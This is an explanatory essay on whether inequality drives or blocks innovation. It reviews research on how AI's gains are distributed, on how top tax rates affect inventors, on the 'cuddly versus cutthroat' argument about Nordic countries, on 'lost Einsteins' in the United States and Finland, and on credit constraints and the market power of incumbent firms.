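Some of the most valuable AI developers were private companies during this period, so ordinary investors could not buy their shares on an exchange. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it, OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Anyone with a pension fund that holds Microsoft shares therefore indirectly owns a tiny part of OpenAI. But if the bottom half of Americans own 1% of Microsoft, as they do of US stocks overall,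 they own only about 0.27% of OpenAI through Microsoft. The foundation's stake can make the company's gains less concentrated if the money goes to charitable purposes.

### What do economists expect?

Barr described two possible futures in a second speech, at Yale in November 2026. If AI companies keep competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026), and small businesses could use skills they cannot afford today. If a handful of companies win, the gains will go mainly to their owners and the labour share will keep falling. Barr did not say which he thinks more likely.

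Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, is more pessimistic. In a Fortune article, he recalls that solving an earlier problem took wartime government intervention, and says the United States now lacks the institutions to do the same. The article also describes Bank of America Institute research that finds productivity gains are going to profits, and compares this pattern to Britain's early factory age, when wages lagged for decades.

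David Autor has made the best-known case that AI could narrow pay gaps. In "Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs" (2024), he argues that AI could let people without elite training do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and engineers. A nurse with a good diagnostic system might treat patients who today need a doctor. That would raise many nurses' pay and reduce the scarcity that makes some professionals rich. The argument depends on AI still needing a person, so it weakens as AI becomes able to do whole jobs alone.

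In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Acemoglu expects that AI will neither increase wage inequality much nor reduce it. He finds that AI affects a wider range of workers than earlier automation did, so it should widen pay gaps less, but that it will raise capital income relative to wages. He also forecasts small productivity gains, assuming that AI will take over only about 5% of tasks within ten years. That share looks far too low for the systems of 2026.

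Larger productivity gains would actually be better for wages. In the calculation by Moll and colleagues, routine automation raised productivity by just 2.4% over 34 years, so a modest rise in the cost of capital was enough to absorb the whole gain. If AI raised productivity by 20% and the cost of capital again rose by 10%, average wages would grow by about 25%. (This holds the capital share at 34.5%. If AI took over so many tasks that the capital share rose steeply, more of the gain would go to owners.)

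Both sides may be right about different kinds of inequality. In *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), the economists Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli apply a similar task model to AI. They find that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing highly paid workers, but increase wealth inequality because those same people own more of the capital that earns higher returns. A lawyer, for example, might lose fees but gain on shares. The top 1% share of income would then depend on whether the group loses more in pay than it gains in capital income. The richest people get most of their income from capital, so they would probably gain overall.

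### Does cheaper AI spread the gains?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold each year. This helps customers, but it also extends automation to more tasks. Suppose a task takes $20 of a worker's time or $30 of AI computing, so the employer gives it to the worker. A year later, the AI costs about $2.30, and the employer saves about $17.70 by switching.

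Who gets the $17.70 depends on how much competition the employer faces. The first firm to switch earns an innovation rent, but any firm can pay for the same AI, so rivals may catch up within months, and customers then get most of the saving. Owners can keep the gain for longer in industries where a few firms dominate or the law keeps newcomers out.

Roytburg says something similar happened in the 1990s. A few technology companies invested first and made the early gains, then cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose. Roytburg says AI may not follow the same timetable, because the AI boom needs much more capital.

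A falling price does not necessarily shrink an AI company's profit. If a company charges $1 for an answer that costs it 50 cents, it keeps half of its revenue. If the price then drops to 8 cents and the cost to 2 cents, it keeps three-quarters, and it may sell many times as many answers. Falling prices are evidence that competition is working only if they fall faster than costs. Barr sees some sign that it is working, and said that competition among AI companies had so far kept access relatively broad, as IANS (2026) reports in *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap*.

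Imitation is also easier for models than for the things needed to build them. Companies such as the Chinese firm DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download and run, which limits what others can charge for similar ones. But data centres can't be copied this way, and few firms can make the most advanced chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, the chip designer Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, so its prices were roughly four times that cost. If models become cheap and interchangeable while chips stay scarce, the rents will move from the owners of AI developers to the owners of chip companies and data centres, who are no less wealthy. Google and Amazon now design their own chips, which could also erode Nvidia's rents. Private data may be harder to match, because a newcomer can't get twenty years of a search engine's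 records of what people clicked on by spending more on chips.

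## Do larger rewards at the top produce more innovation?

The best-known argument that inequality causes innovation is about incentives. If a successful invention makes its owner rich, more people will try to invent something, and they will try harder. A country that narrows the gap in income between those who succeed and those who fail would then get fewer new products.

In this argument, innovators are motivated by the prize, meaning how much better off success would leave them than failure, after tax. The top 1% income share is only a by-product, which combines the prizes innovators have already won with the incomes of bankers, surgeons, car dealers and heirs. If land rents double, the top share rises, but a programmer with an idea for a company has no more reason to start it. If pay in finance doubles, the programmer may have less reason to start it, because a career in finance has become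 more attractive.

A tax cut can therefore raise both top incomes and patenting even if inequality causes no innovation. Suppose a state cuts its top tax rate. Patents rise by 8% because inventors keep more of what they earn, and the top share rises by 5%, partly because executives push harder for raises. A comparison with a state that left its taxes alone would suggest that patents have an elasticity of 1.6 with respect to the top share. But if a property boom had raised the top share by the same 5%, patents might not have changed. Studies of taxes can thus show whether larger after-tax rewards increase innovation, which is a narrower question than whether inequality does.

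### Taxes and American inventors

*Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) matches the patents of 1.74 million inventors in the United States between 1940 and 2000 with state and federal tax rates. It measures taxes by the fraction of an extra dollar that a taxpayer keeps, called the keep rate here. If the tax rate falls from 40% to 34%, the keep rate rises from 60% to 66%, an increase of 10%.

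In comparisons of states over time, the number of patents has an elasticity of 1.8 with respect to the keep rate (the share left after tax) for personal income and 2.8 for company profits. A 10% higher keep rate for personal income would thus go with about 19% more patents. Comparing changes over 10 to 20 years, which does more to remove other differences between states, lowers the estimates to between 0.8 and 1.5 for personal income and between 1.3 and 2.0 for company profits.

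A state may cut taxes as part of a wider effort to attract business, so Akcigit and colleagues also use an instrument. They calculate how each state's combined tax rate would have changed if only federal law had changed and the state's tax law had stayed as it was five years earlier. A federal change affects states differently because people can deduct state taxes from their federal taxable income, and some states allow the reverse. The instrumented elasticities are somewhat larger, at 2.3 and 3.5. This is a good instrument because no single state controls federal law, but it typically creates a difference between states of only about half a percentage point of tax.

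Akcigit and colleagues also study unusually large state tax changes. Three to four years after a large increase, a state has 12 to 15% fewer patents than a weighted average of similar states. They convert this into an elasticity of about 2 for personal taxes, which is close to their other results, but they divide by the percentage change in the tax rate instead of the keep rate. A typical large increase of 2.25 points, from an average rate of 34%, lowers the keep rate by only 3.4%, so the elasticity comparable with the others is about 4. An effect that large is hard to attribute to taxes alone, so these states were probably changing in other ways too.

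The more convincing evidence comes from comparing inventors who live in the same state in the same year. Prolific inventors usually earn more, so a tax increase on high incomes affects them more than other inventors. Akcigit and colleagues assign the most prolific tenth of inventors the tax rate at the 90th percentile of income, and everyone else the rate at the median. They then test whether the prolific inventors' output falls relative to the others' when their taxes rise by more. A recession or a new state university does not distort this comparison if it affects both groups equally. Among inventors with at least one patent, the elasticity is 0.8 for patents and 1.1 for citations. Citations per patent hardly change, so lower taxes seem to bring more inventions of about the same average quality.

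### New inventions or new addresses?

If an inventor moves from Ohio to Texas, Texas gains patents but the United States does not. Akcigit and colleagues therefore estimate how inventors choose where to live. The number of inventors who stay in their home state has an elasticity of only about 0.1 with respect to the personal keep rate, while the number who come from other states has an elasticity of about 1. They combine these figures with their estimates of how much each inventor produces. The next table splits the resulting state-level elasticities into the part due to inventors moving and the part due to changes in each inventor's output.

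| Source of the change in a state's patents | Personal tax | Company tax |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors produce more | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Inventors relocate | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Personal taxes mostly affect how much people invent, while company taxes mostly affect where they do it. The overall elasticity of 1.5 is less certain than it looks, because more than a third of it comes from inventors who do not work for companies. They produce only 14% of patents, and their estimated elasticity of 4.1 has a wide margin of error.

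The study is a limited test of the argument about great fortunes. It uses the tax rate on a good professional salary, which is far below the income of the top 1%. Founders often receive their reward as capital gains, which the federal government taxes at separate rates that the study does not examine. The effects are weaker after 1970. Because everyone in the data has at least one patent, Akcigit and colleagues cannot tell whether taxes keep people from becoming inventors.

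Relocation matters between countries too. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016) use patent records from 1977 to 2003 to study the top 1% of inventors. They compare how top tax rates affect inventors of different quality, since the best are the most likely to pay those rates. The elasticity of the number of star inventors in a country with respect to the keep rate (one minus the top tax rate) is 0.03 for those from that country and about 1 for foreigners.

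If a country with 1,000 star inventors of its own and 100 from abroad cuts its top tax rate from 50% to 45%, the keep rate rises by 10%, from 50% to 55%, and the country retains about three more of its own stars and gains about ten foreign ones. Other countries lose most of those 13 people, so the world gains new inventions only if the inventors work better in their new home. Few inventors move abroad. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Makes an Inventor a Superstar?*, 4.6% of stars do, compared with 0.6% of typical inventors. The 2015 version also reports that stars at multinational companies respond more to tax differences, while those whose employer does much of its research in a country respond less to that country's taxes.

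### Do lower top taxes bring in new inventors?

Bell, Chetty and colleagues, in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (2019), argue that cutting top tax rates would persuade few people to become inventors. In their tax records of 1.2 million inventors, the top 1% receive more than 22% of the group's income. Choosing a career as an inventor is therefore something like entering a lottery. The top tax rate affects only the winners, who are already so rich that a little more or less money hardly matters to them.

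Suppose a new company offers a 1% chance of $10 million and a 99% chance of $80,000. If the government cuts the tax on the $10 million from 50% to 25%, the winner keeps $7.5 million instead of $5 million. The average payoff rises by 19%, from $129,200 to $154,200. But a cautious person who values a 10% raise equally at any income would value the tax cut only as much as a guaranteed raise of 0.4%, or about $320 on a salary of $80,000.

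Marginal Revolution's *Do tax cuts produce more Einsteins?* (2019) adds that the newcomers a tax cut attracts may be marginal innovators, while a few top performers make the most important contributions. Those few earn so much that higher taxes would not deter them. Bell and colleagues think childhood contact with inventors matters more than taxes.

The argument is persuasive for a young person choosing a career, but less so for people who already know they will pay the top rate. *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2022) cites estimates from the appendix to the study of American inventors that separate the two groups. When the tax rate on high incomes changes, the elasticity of patents with respect to the keep rate is 0.18 or less for ordinary inventors and 0.8 to 0.9 for the most prolific tenth. Jones estimates that this tenth produces about 30% of patents and 45% of citations,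 so the elasticity for all inventors together would be between 0.24 and 0.41 even if the others did not respond. Most of these prolific inventors are probably well-paid engineers, not billionaires, so Marginal Revolution could still be right about the very richest.

Jones also cites a study of entrepreneurs with venture capital by the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward. Nearly three-quarters received nothing when their company was sold, closed or listed on the stock market, and a few received over a billion dollars. To a fairly cautious person, such a gamble is worth only slightly more than zero. Jones infers that taxes on the winners could matter a great deal, whereas Bell and colleagues conclude the opposite from similarly skewed rewards. Jones could be right if many potential founders are almost indifferent between starting a company and keeping their job, because a small change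 would then be enough to sway them. Founders also need investors, and a venture capital fund spreads its money over many companies, so its return depends on the average payoff, which rose by 19% in the example.

### How spillovers change the best top tax rate

In the usual theory of taxation, a surgeon who works less because of high taxes loses income, but the rest of the country loses little apart from tax revenue. Jones argues that innovators are different because any number of people can use an idea at once, and the inventor receives only part of its value, so when taxes discourage an inventor, workers and customers lose as well.

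A government could pay for research directly and still tax high incomes heavily. Jones replies that subsidies miss much of the innovation that matters, such as new business methods. Walmart, for example, reported no R&D spending in 2018.

The central calculation is short. Let γ measure how strongly output depends on ideas, and ζ how strongly top earners' effort depends on their keep rate. In the long run, if managers' effort is left aside, GDP is proportional to:

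keep rate^(γ × ζ)

Jones's middle values are γ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.2, so the exponent is 0.1. If the top tax rate rises from 50% to 75%, the keep rate halves and GDP falls by about 7%. The top rate applies to income worth about 10% of GDP, so the extra 25 points of tax raise at most 2.5% of GDP. Sharing that revenue among the bottom 90% would raise their incomes by at most 2.8%, less than the 7% they lose from the fall in GDP.

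The next table shows the top tax rate that would be best for workers in Jones's full calculation. A negative rate is a subsidy.

| Importance of ideas (γ) | ζ = 0.1 | ζ = 0.2 | ζ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| 1/8 | 78% | 57% | 38% |
| 1/4 | 68% | 40% | 15% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 9% | −26% |
| 1 | 18% | −43% | −90% |

Economists do not know γ well enough to choose a row of the table. Jones considers everything from 1/8 to 1 plausible, and presents the table as a reason to take ideas into account, not as a recommendation. The calculation also compares only long-run outcomes. Redistribution helps people immediately, while the loss from having fewer ideas builds up over decades, so counting the years before then would probably raise the best rate.

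A more serious problem is that all workers in the model earn about the same. Jones writes that even if the whole 2.5% of GDP went to the poorer half of the population, their incomes would rise by only 5%, which would not make up for the 7% loss. The 5% figure is correct only if the poorer half earns half of all income, and in the United States it earns far less. If its share is 15%, the same money raises its income by about 17%, so it gains from the higher tax despite the 7% loss. Jones's result may hold for the bottom 90% as a group but not for the people redistribution is mainly meant to help.

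The theory also doesn't easily explain why growth was fast in the postwar decades, when the top US tax rate exceeded 90% for much of the time, or why growth slowed as the rate came down. Jones suggests that heavy public spending on basic research may have hidden the harm from high taxes, and that growth might have slowed even more without the later tax cuts. Both are possible, but they make the theory hard to test.

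Even if Jones is right, the model does not imply that a higher top income share causes innovation. In the model, entrepreneurs and managers receive a fixed share of pretax income whatever the tax rate, so a tax cut leads to more ideas and higher GDP without changing the pretax top share.

### Do equal countries depend on unequal ones?

Sweden and Denmark are rich and much more equal than the United States, which seems to show that an advanced economy does not need large prizes. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2017), in *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World*, reply that such countries may rely on inventions from less equal ones. Their argument has three steps:

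1. Entrepreneurs try harder when success pays much more than failure. Insurance against failure makes their lives safer but weakens this incentive.
2. Countries can adopt technology developed elsewhere, so an invention in one country speeds up progress in all of them.
3. If no country offers large prizes, technology advances slowly, and a country that contributes a lot to it gains by offering them. Once one country does so, the others can insure their entrepreneurs at little cost to world progress.

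The world then settles into a pattern where "cutthroat" leaders innovate more and "cuddly" followers offer more social insurance. The followers are poorer but can grow just as fast. If technology advances by 2% a year and a follower stays ten years behind, its income stays 18% lower than the leaders'.

In an earlier version, *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?* (2012), Acemoglu and colleagues add that people in the follower countries may be better off overall because they face less risk. The leader cannot copy these countries without slowing technological progress everywhere. Strong unions or social democratic parties can benefit a country by ruling out the cutthroat model, which leaves another country to adopt it.

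This is a theory of how such a pattern could arise, and the Nordic countries may not fit it. The Finnish economists Mika Maliranta, Niku Määttänen and Vesa Vihriälä objected in a 2012 column that common measures do not show the Nordic countries to be less innovative than the United States. Sweden and the United States spend about the same share of GDP on R&D. The Linux operating system began in Finland, and the Danish company Novo Nordisk developed some of the first highly effective weight-loss drugs.

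In "Leaders and Followers" (2015), Joseph Stiglitz disputed the first step, arguing that a safety net can encourage innovation because people take more risks when failure will not ruin them. The two sides are partly describing different decisions. Insurance may make a founder work less hard on an existing company, but it may also persuade someone to leave a safe job and start one. A country can widen the gap between success and failure by rewarding success more or by making failure more painful, and the second may well discourage cautious people from trying.

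The Nordic examples are also inconclusive. Novo Nordisk earns a large part of its revenue in the United States, where drug prices are high, so part of the reward for Danish research comes from the American market. Sweden taxes wages heavily, but it abolished its inheritance tax in 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007, and it has many billionaires for its size. Swedish founders can become very rich even though ordinary wages are fairly equal.

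*Does income redistribution impede innovation?* (Brzezinski, 2022) uses data on 34 advanced and emerging economies between 1980 and 2010 and finds no sign that countries innovate less when their governments redistribute more from the top.

That is evidence against a large effect, but it does not contradict the results on American inventors. Redistribution includes government spending as well as taxes. A tax that discourages some inventors may pay for schools and universities that train others, and the two effects could cancel out. Innovative countries may also be able to afford more redistribution, which would hide some of the harm. National data are also poorly suited to finding small effects, as the conflicting results on patents and top income shares across countries show.

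### Lower taxes and harder bargaining

Cutting top tax rates can also raise top incomes without any innovation. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2014), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, distinguish three ways in which high earners respond to a lower rate. They may work harder, hide or shelter less of their income, or bargain harder for pay. All three raise the recorded top income share, but only harder work makes the economy produce more. Successful bargaining takes money from shareholders or other employees.

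The top federal income tax rate in the United States fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. An executive who won a $1 million raise would keep $300,000 of it at a 70% rate and $720,000 at a 28% rate. The cut therefore gave executives much more to gain from pressing the board for higher pay or filling it with friends.

Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva compare 18 rich countries since 1975 and find that those with larger cuts in top tax rates had larger increases in the top 1%'s share of income, but did not grow faster. If the cuts had mainly made top earners more productive, these countries should also have grown faster. They also find that luck affects American chief executives' pay more when top tax rates are low. Across countries, chief executives earn more where top taxes are lower, even in companies of similar size and performance, and the link is stronger in poorly governed companies.

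Their formula shows why it matters how the three responses divide. Leaving tax avoidance aside, the best top rate is:

(1 + a × bargaining elasticity) / (1 + a × total elasticity)

Here a is the inverse of Pareto inequality, about 1.5 in the United States. With a total elasticity of 0.5, the best top tax rate is 57% if top earners respond only by changing how hard they work. If bargaining accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5, the best rate is 83%. Jones finds much lower rates because in that model everyone else loses when top earners work less, whereas everyone else gains when top earners bargain less.

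Other economists doubt that bargaining explains so much. In "It's the Market" (2013), Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh point out that incomes also soared among hedge fund managers, lawyers and professional athletes, who do not negotiate their pay with a friendly board. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in 2008 that executive pay rose because companies grew larger, which makes a slightly better chief executive worth much more to them. Neither argument explains why pay for luck increases when taxes fall, but both suggest that much of the rise in top pay would have happened without harder bargaining.

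The evidence on growth is also disputed. In "Marginal Tax Rates and Income" (2018), Karel Mertens and José Luis Montiel Olea use American tax changes that were not responses to the state of the economy. They estimate that a tax cut for the top 1% alone would raise output and other people's incomes in the short run, but also increase inequality. By contrast, David Hope and Julian Limberg found in 2022 that major tax cuts for the rich in 18 countries over 50 years raised the top 1%'s share of income, with no significant effect on growth or unemployment.

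Such comparisons could easily miss an effect on innovation. If a top tax cut raised GDP by 7% over 30 years, as in Jones's example, annual growth would be only about 0.2 percentage points higher, much less than the usual differences in growth between rich countries. So the lack of faster growth is good evidence against the claim that top tax cuts quickly make everyone better off, but weak evidence that they have no effect on innovation.

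## Does inequality keep people from innovating?

The argument for large prizes assumes that people with talent and ideas can compete for them, but many may be unable to. A child from a poor family may never think of becoming an inventor, an adult without savings may be unable to start a company, and established owners may keep competitors out. More equal incomes would not necessarily remove any of these obstacles.

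### Who becomes an inventor?

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) link patent records to tax records for 16.4 million Americans born between 1980 and 1984 and for their parents. By their early thirties, about eight in 1,000 children from the richest 1% of families had applied for or received a patent, ten times the rate among children from families with below-median income. The pattern is very similar for highly cited patents, so the gap is not just due to rich children filing more trivial patents.

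A shortage of money can't be the whole explanation, because the rate of invention still rises by 22% between the 95th and the 99th percentile of parents' income, where few families struggle to pay for an education. The link between invention and parents' income also isn't unusual, since children from the top 1% are 27 times as likely as those from the poorer half to reach the top 1% themselves.

To see how much of the gap reflects ability, Bell and colleagues use the maths scores of about 430,000 children who attended New York City's public schools.

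| Children in New York public schools | Inventors per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Richest fifth of families | 1.93 |
| All other families | 0.52 |
| All other families, if their third-grade scores matched those of the richest fifth | 0.96 |

Scores at about age eight account for 31% of the gap. Among children who scored in the top 5%, those from the richest fifth of families were still more than twice as likely as the rest to become inventors.

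By eighth grade, test scores account for 48% of the gap. Bell and colleagues extend this trend back and conclude that ability would explain only about 6% of the gap at birth. This is a guess, because it assumes that the trend was the same before anyone took a test. They acknowledge that tests may also measure ability better in older children, and only 452 of the New York children became inventors.

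The few inventors from poor families receive about as many citations for their patents as other inventors do. If the obstacles kept out only people with mediocre ideas, these inventors should be better than average. Bell and colleagues therefore infer that the country is losing some people who would have made important inventions. They call these people "lost Einsteins".

They also calculate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from lower-income families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth. Much of this increase is unrelated to income. Men make up 82% of inventors aged 40, so if women invented at the same rate as men, the total would be about 1.6 times as large. Family income and race account for the remaining factor of 2.5. The number of useful inventions would probably rise by less than the number of inventors,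 because the newcomers would compete with existing inventors for research jobs and funding.

### Does contact with inventors matter?

Among children whose fathers were inventors, 18 in 1,000 became inventors themselves, compared with two in 1,000 other children. The difference could be due to inherited talent or to what children learn at home. To separate the two, Bell and colleagues use the patent office's 445 technology classes. Nearly one in 1,000 inventors' children patented in exactly their father's class, while fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 patented in the most similar other class. Inherited talent probably doesn't explain this gap, because a child may inherit a talent for engineering but is unlikely to inherit one for amplifiers instead of antennas.

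Children who become inventors also tend to patent in the same technology classes as their parents' colleagues and their neighbours. Bell and colleagues estimate that a child who moves from an area with little patenting, such as New Orleans, to one with a lot, such as Austin, is 17 to 50% more likely to become an inventor.

These results show that contact affects what people invent, but they are weaker evidence that it affects how many people invent. A girl who would otherwise have patented antennas may choose amplifiers because her father works on them, which changes her field but not the number of inventors.

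The comparison of boys and girls is more helpful here because it concerns whether children become inventors at all. Girls are more likely to become inventors if they grow up where more women invent, but the number of male inventors nearby has no clear effect on them. Bell and colleagues estimate that the gender gap in invention would be about half as large if girls had as much contact with female inventors as boys have with male ones.

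Income inequality could reduce poor children's contact with inventors by separating rich and poor into different neighbourhoods. But in a town without inventors, a cash transfer to poor families would do little to increase that contact.

### Why is the gap just as wide in Finland?

Finland is a good test of whether more equal incomes would bring more equal chances to invent. Its income inequality is low, and people born since the mid-1960s have had free education through university. But children of high-income parents are about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the lowest-income parents, much as in the United States. The same difference in income rank also represents less money in Finland than in the United States, so it is hard to attribute the gap to money alone.

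*Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the gap to parents' education. The study covers 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981, of whom 9,844 became inventors. In the full group, 6% had a parent with a master's degree, compared with 19% of male inventors and 24% of female inventors. Among people whose parents had similar education, the link between parents' income and invention is much weaker.

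Educated parents may differ from others in ways besides education, so Aghion and colleagues estimate the effect of parents' education using the distance between a parent's birthplace and the nearest university when the parent was 19. Finland opened several new universities in those years, which brought a university closer to some people but not others. Having a parent with a master's degree raises the chance of becoming an inventor by an estimated 3.3 percentage points, about five times the average chance of 0.67%.

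This estimate applies to families where a parent went to university because one was nearby. For a randomly chosen person, Aghion and colleagues put the effect at about 1.5 points, which is still more than twice the average chance. A new university may also have improved local schools or attracted high-technology employers, which could have helped the next generation directly. Aghion and colleagues control for the income and education of other people born in the same town and year as the parent, which should remove part of this direct effect.

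Inherited ability explains some of the effect too. For men born from 1961 onwards, the economists have scores from the army's intelligence test. When they control for the scores, the estimated effect of a parent's degree falls from 4.6 to 2.9 points.

*The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same project, gives ability a larger role. According to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), IQ accounts for 66% of the variation that the model captures in who becomes an inventor, and parents' education for 16%. For lawyers, parents' education is the most important factor, at 53%. But a preliminary version, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), attributes 81.7% to the child's own education and only 16.8% to IQ for inventors. The results probably differ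 because clever children stay in school longer, so a model that leaves out the child's education counts the effect of those extra years as an effect of IQ.

The 2017 paper also finds that a high IQ raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor more if the father is rich. Even in Finland, talented children from poorer families therefore seem to be missing chances to become inventors.

Schools may be able to narrow the gap. Until the 1970s, Finland sorted children at age 11 into an academic and a vocational track. A reform postponed the choice until 16. People born in 1956–60 went through the old system, and those born in 1966–70 went through the new one. Between the two groups, the chance of becoming an inventor rose most for children of middle-income parents, and the estimated effect of a parent's degree fell from 4.5 to 3.3 points. Aghion and colleagues consider this strong evidence that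 the reform helped, but the margins of error are so wide that the fall could easily be due to chance. The simple correlation between parents' degrees and invention rose.

In both countries, talented children from modest backgrounds invent less than they could. But the Finnish results suggest that access to education matters more than income equality.

### Can people without wealth finance an idea?

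Someone who has an idea needs money to develop it. With the same idea and the same attitude to risk, a poorer person has more reason to turn down a risky project. Suppose a new business costs $40,000 and has an even chance of failing completely or returning $100,000, for an average profit of $10,000. A person with $50,000 would end up with $10,000 or $110,000. If this person cares about percentage changes in wealth, the gamble is only as good as having about $33,000 for certain, so it is better to refuse and keep the $50,000. For a person with $1 million who judges risk the same way, the gamble is as good as having about $1,009,000, so it is worth taking.

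Brien (2021), in *Wealth Inequality, Uninsurable Entrepreneurial Risk and Firms Markup*, presents a model of innovation in which poorer households are less willing or able to risk starting a firm when wealth is more concentrated. This affects how many firms enter and how much market power existing firms have.

Inequality should keep fewer people from innovating where credit markets are good, because a bank that can judge a project will lend to someone without savings. *Inequality, Financial Development and Economic Growth in the OECD, 1870-2011* (Madsen, Islam and Doucouliagos, 2016) tests this with 142 years of data on 21 countries. It finds that inequality slows economic growth where financial markets are poorly or moderately developed, and speeds it up where they are advanced.

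Doucouliagos's *This theory about inequality might have just been debunked* compares patents with the Gini coefficient and the income share of the top 10%. It reports that inequality reduces innovation, but that the effect weakens once credit exceeds 108% of GDP. Credit averaged 56% of GDP across countries in 2016, and 28% in the least developed ones. If the harm shrinks steadily as credit grows and disappears at 108%, the average country suffers about half as much harm as a country with no credit, and the least developed countries about three-quarters as much. This estimate applies results from rich countries to poor ones, whose banks and legal systems may work differently.

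Doucouliagos also points out that the Gini fell by about 40% between 1870 and 1977 while people became more innovative. This is weak evidence that inequality keeps people from innovating, because American patents and top income shares both rose steeply after the early 1980s.

The better evidence uses the influence of communism from abroad as an instrument for inequality. Presumably, governments facing a communist threat redistributed more income to keep workers loyal. But the same threat also led governments to spend heavily on research. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, for example, the United States greatly expanded its funding for science. Rivalry with communism could therefore have reduced inequality and separately increased patenting, which would make inequality look more harmful to innovation than it was.

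More credit may not reduce inequality itself for long, either. Makhlouf, Kellard and Vinogradov's *Finance-Inequality Nexus* finds that, in OECD countries over the same period, financial development reduces inequality at first, but the benefit disappears within a few years and more finance eventually increases inequality.

### Local wealth and new firms

Comparing places within the United States avoids some of the differences between countries. *Household Inequality, Entrepreneurial Dynamism, and Corporate Financing* (Ongena, Braggion and Dwarkasing, 2021) finds that metropolitan areas with more unequal wealth have fewer new firms, fewer closures and a smaller proportion of high-tech businesses. It estimates local wealth inequality from financial income, home equity and the distribution of farmland in 1880.

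The instrument is how land was distributed under the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave settlers plots of up to 160 acres if they lived on the land and farmed it. Places where many families received similar plots started out with more equal wealth. Today's start-ups can't have influenced land grants in the nineteenth century, so reverse causation is not a problem. But small landowners may also have voted for better schools or founded more local banks, and these could help new firms today even if wealth has since become unequal.

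Braggion, Dwarkasing and Ongena also studied how entrepreneurs raise money. *Household wealth inequality, entrepreneurs' financial constraints, and the great recession* (2017) finds that in more unequal counties, owners of young firms are less likely to apply for loans because they expect to be refused, and they put more of their own money into the business. These counties also have fewer bank branches per person. This fits the theory well, although banks may avoid such counties for other reasons.

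High top incomes could make credit scarcer for small firms in another way. In "Income Inequality and Job Creation" (2022), Sebastian Doerr, Thomas Drechsel and Donggyu Lee argue that rich households keep less of their savings in bank deposits and more in shares and bonds. Large companies can sell shares and bonds, but small firms depend on banks, which use deposits to make loans. When more income goes to the top, bank loans therefore become relatively more expensive and small firms create fewer jobs. They find support for this in data on American states. In their model, the rise in top incomes explains 13% of the fall in small firms' share of employment since 1980.

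That is a modest effect on jobs. The effect on innovation could be even smaller, because most small firms are restaurants, shops and building companies that never patent anything. Rich people also provide some of the venture capital for technology start-ups, which could offset part of the effect.

### Do protected firms innovate less?

An established firm has less reason to innovate if it already earns high profits without doing so. In the mark-up model of Aghion and colleagues, higher profits without innovation can raise inequality and reduce innovation at the same time. If H is the high mark-up and L is the low one, the owner keeps 1 − 1/H of sales after innovating and 1 − 1/L otherwise, so the gain from innovating is 1/L − 1/H. The chance that the established firm innovates is this gain divided by a measure of research costs.

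Suppose H is 1.5, and new rules raise L from 1.2 to 1.3 by making it harder for rivals to imitate old products. The table is based on the assumption that innovation by newcomers falls in the same proportion as innovation by incumbents.

| Outcome | L = 1.2 | L = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's share of sales without innovating | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Owner's share of sales after innovating | 33.3% | 33.3% |
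| Gain from innovating, as a share of sales | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| Sectors with a fresh innovation | 20% | 12.3% |
| Owners' share of all income | 20% | 24.3% |

The incentive to innovate falls by 38%, but the owners' share of income still rises by more than four percentage points, because the higher profits of firms that don't innovate outweigh the lost innovation rents.

Newcomers might cut back less than incumbents, because they have no existing profits to rely on. If newcomers made half of the innovations at first and continued at the same rate, 16.2% of sectors would have a fresh innovation and the owners' share would be 24.7%. But a higher L gives incumbents more to lose to a newcomer, and so more reason to lobby against entry. In the data on American states, such lobbying is associated with higher top incomes.

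In this example, weaker competition causes both the inequality and the fall in innovation. A tax on the owners that left L unchanged would reduce after-tax inequality without giving incumbents a reason to innovate more. Inequality becomes a cause only if rich owners use their money to obtain the protection. That is plausible but hard to distinguish from the case in which protection made them rich.

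Incumbents can also hire the people who might otherwise compete with them. In "Where Have All the 'Creative Talents' Gone?" (2023), Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag follow the careers of more than 760,000 American inventors. They find that inventors increasingly work for large, established firms and are less likely to start their own. Compared with inventors who join young firms, those who join incumbents earn 12.6% more, but their innovative output falls by 6 to 11%.

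Akcigit and Goldschlag explain this with a model in which an incumbent pays an inventor well and then leaves the idea unused, because a new product would compete with its existing ones. There could also be more innocent explanations, such as a large firm moving a successful inventor into management or assigning work that improves its products without leading to patents. Even if the model is right, the study shows that market power can hold back innovation, not that income inequality does.

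### Do more unequal places innovate less?

Economists have also regressed innovation directly on inequality. Dorn and Kiedaisch study the flow of patents into countries, meaning applications for inventions already patented elsewhere. They find that inequality is more likely to increase this flow in countries with a large population and a low GDP. This flow measures where companies seek protection for their inventions, so the result provides little evidence about whether inequality stops a country's own people from inventing.

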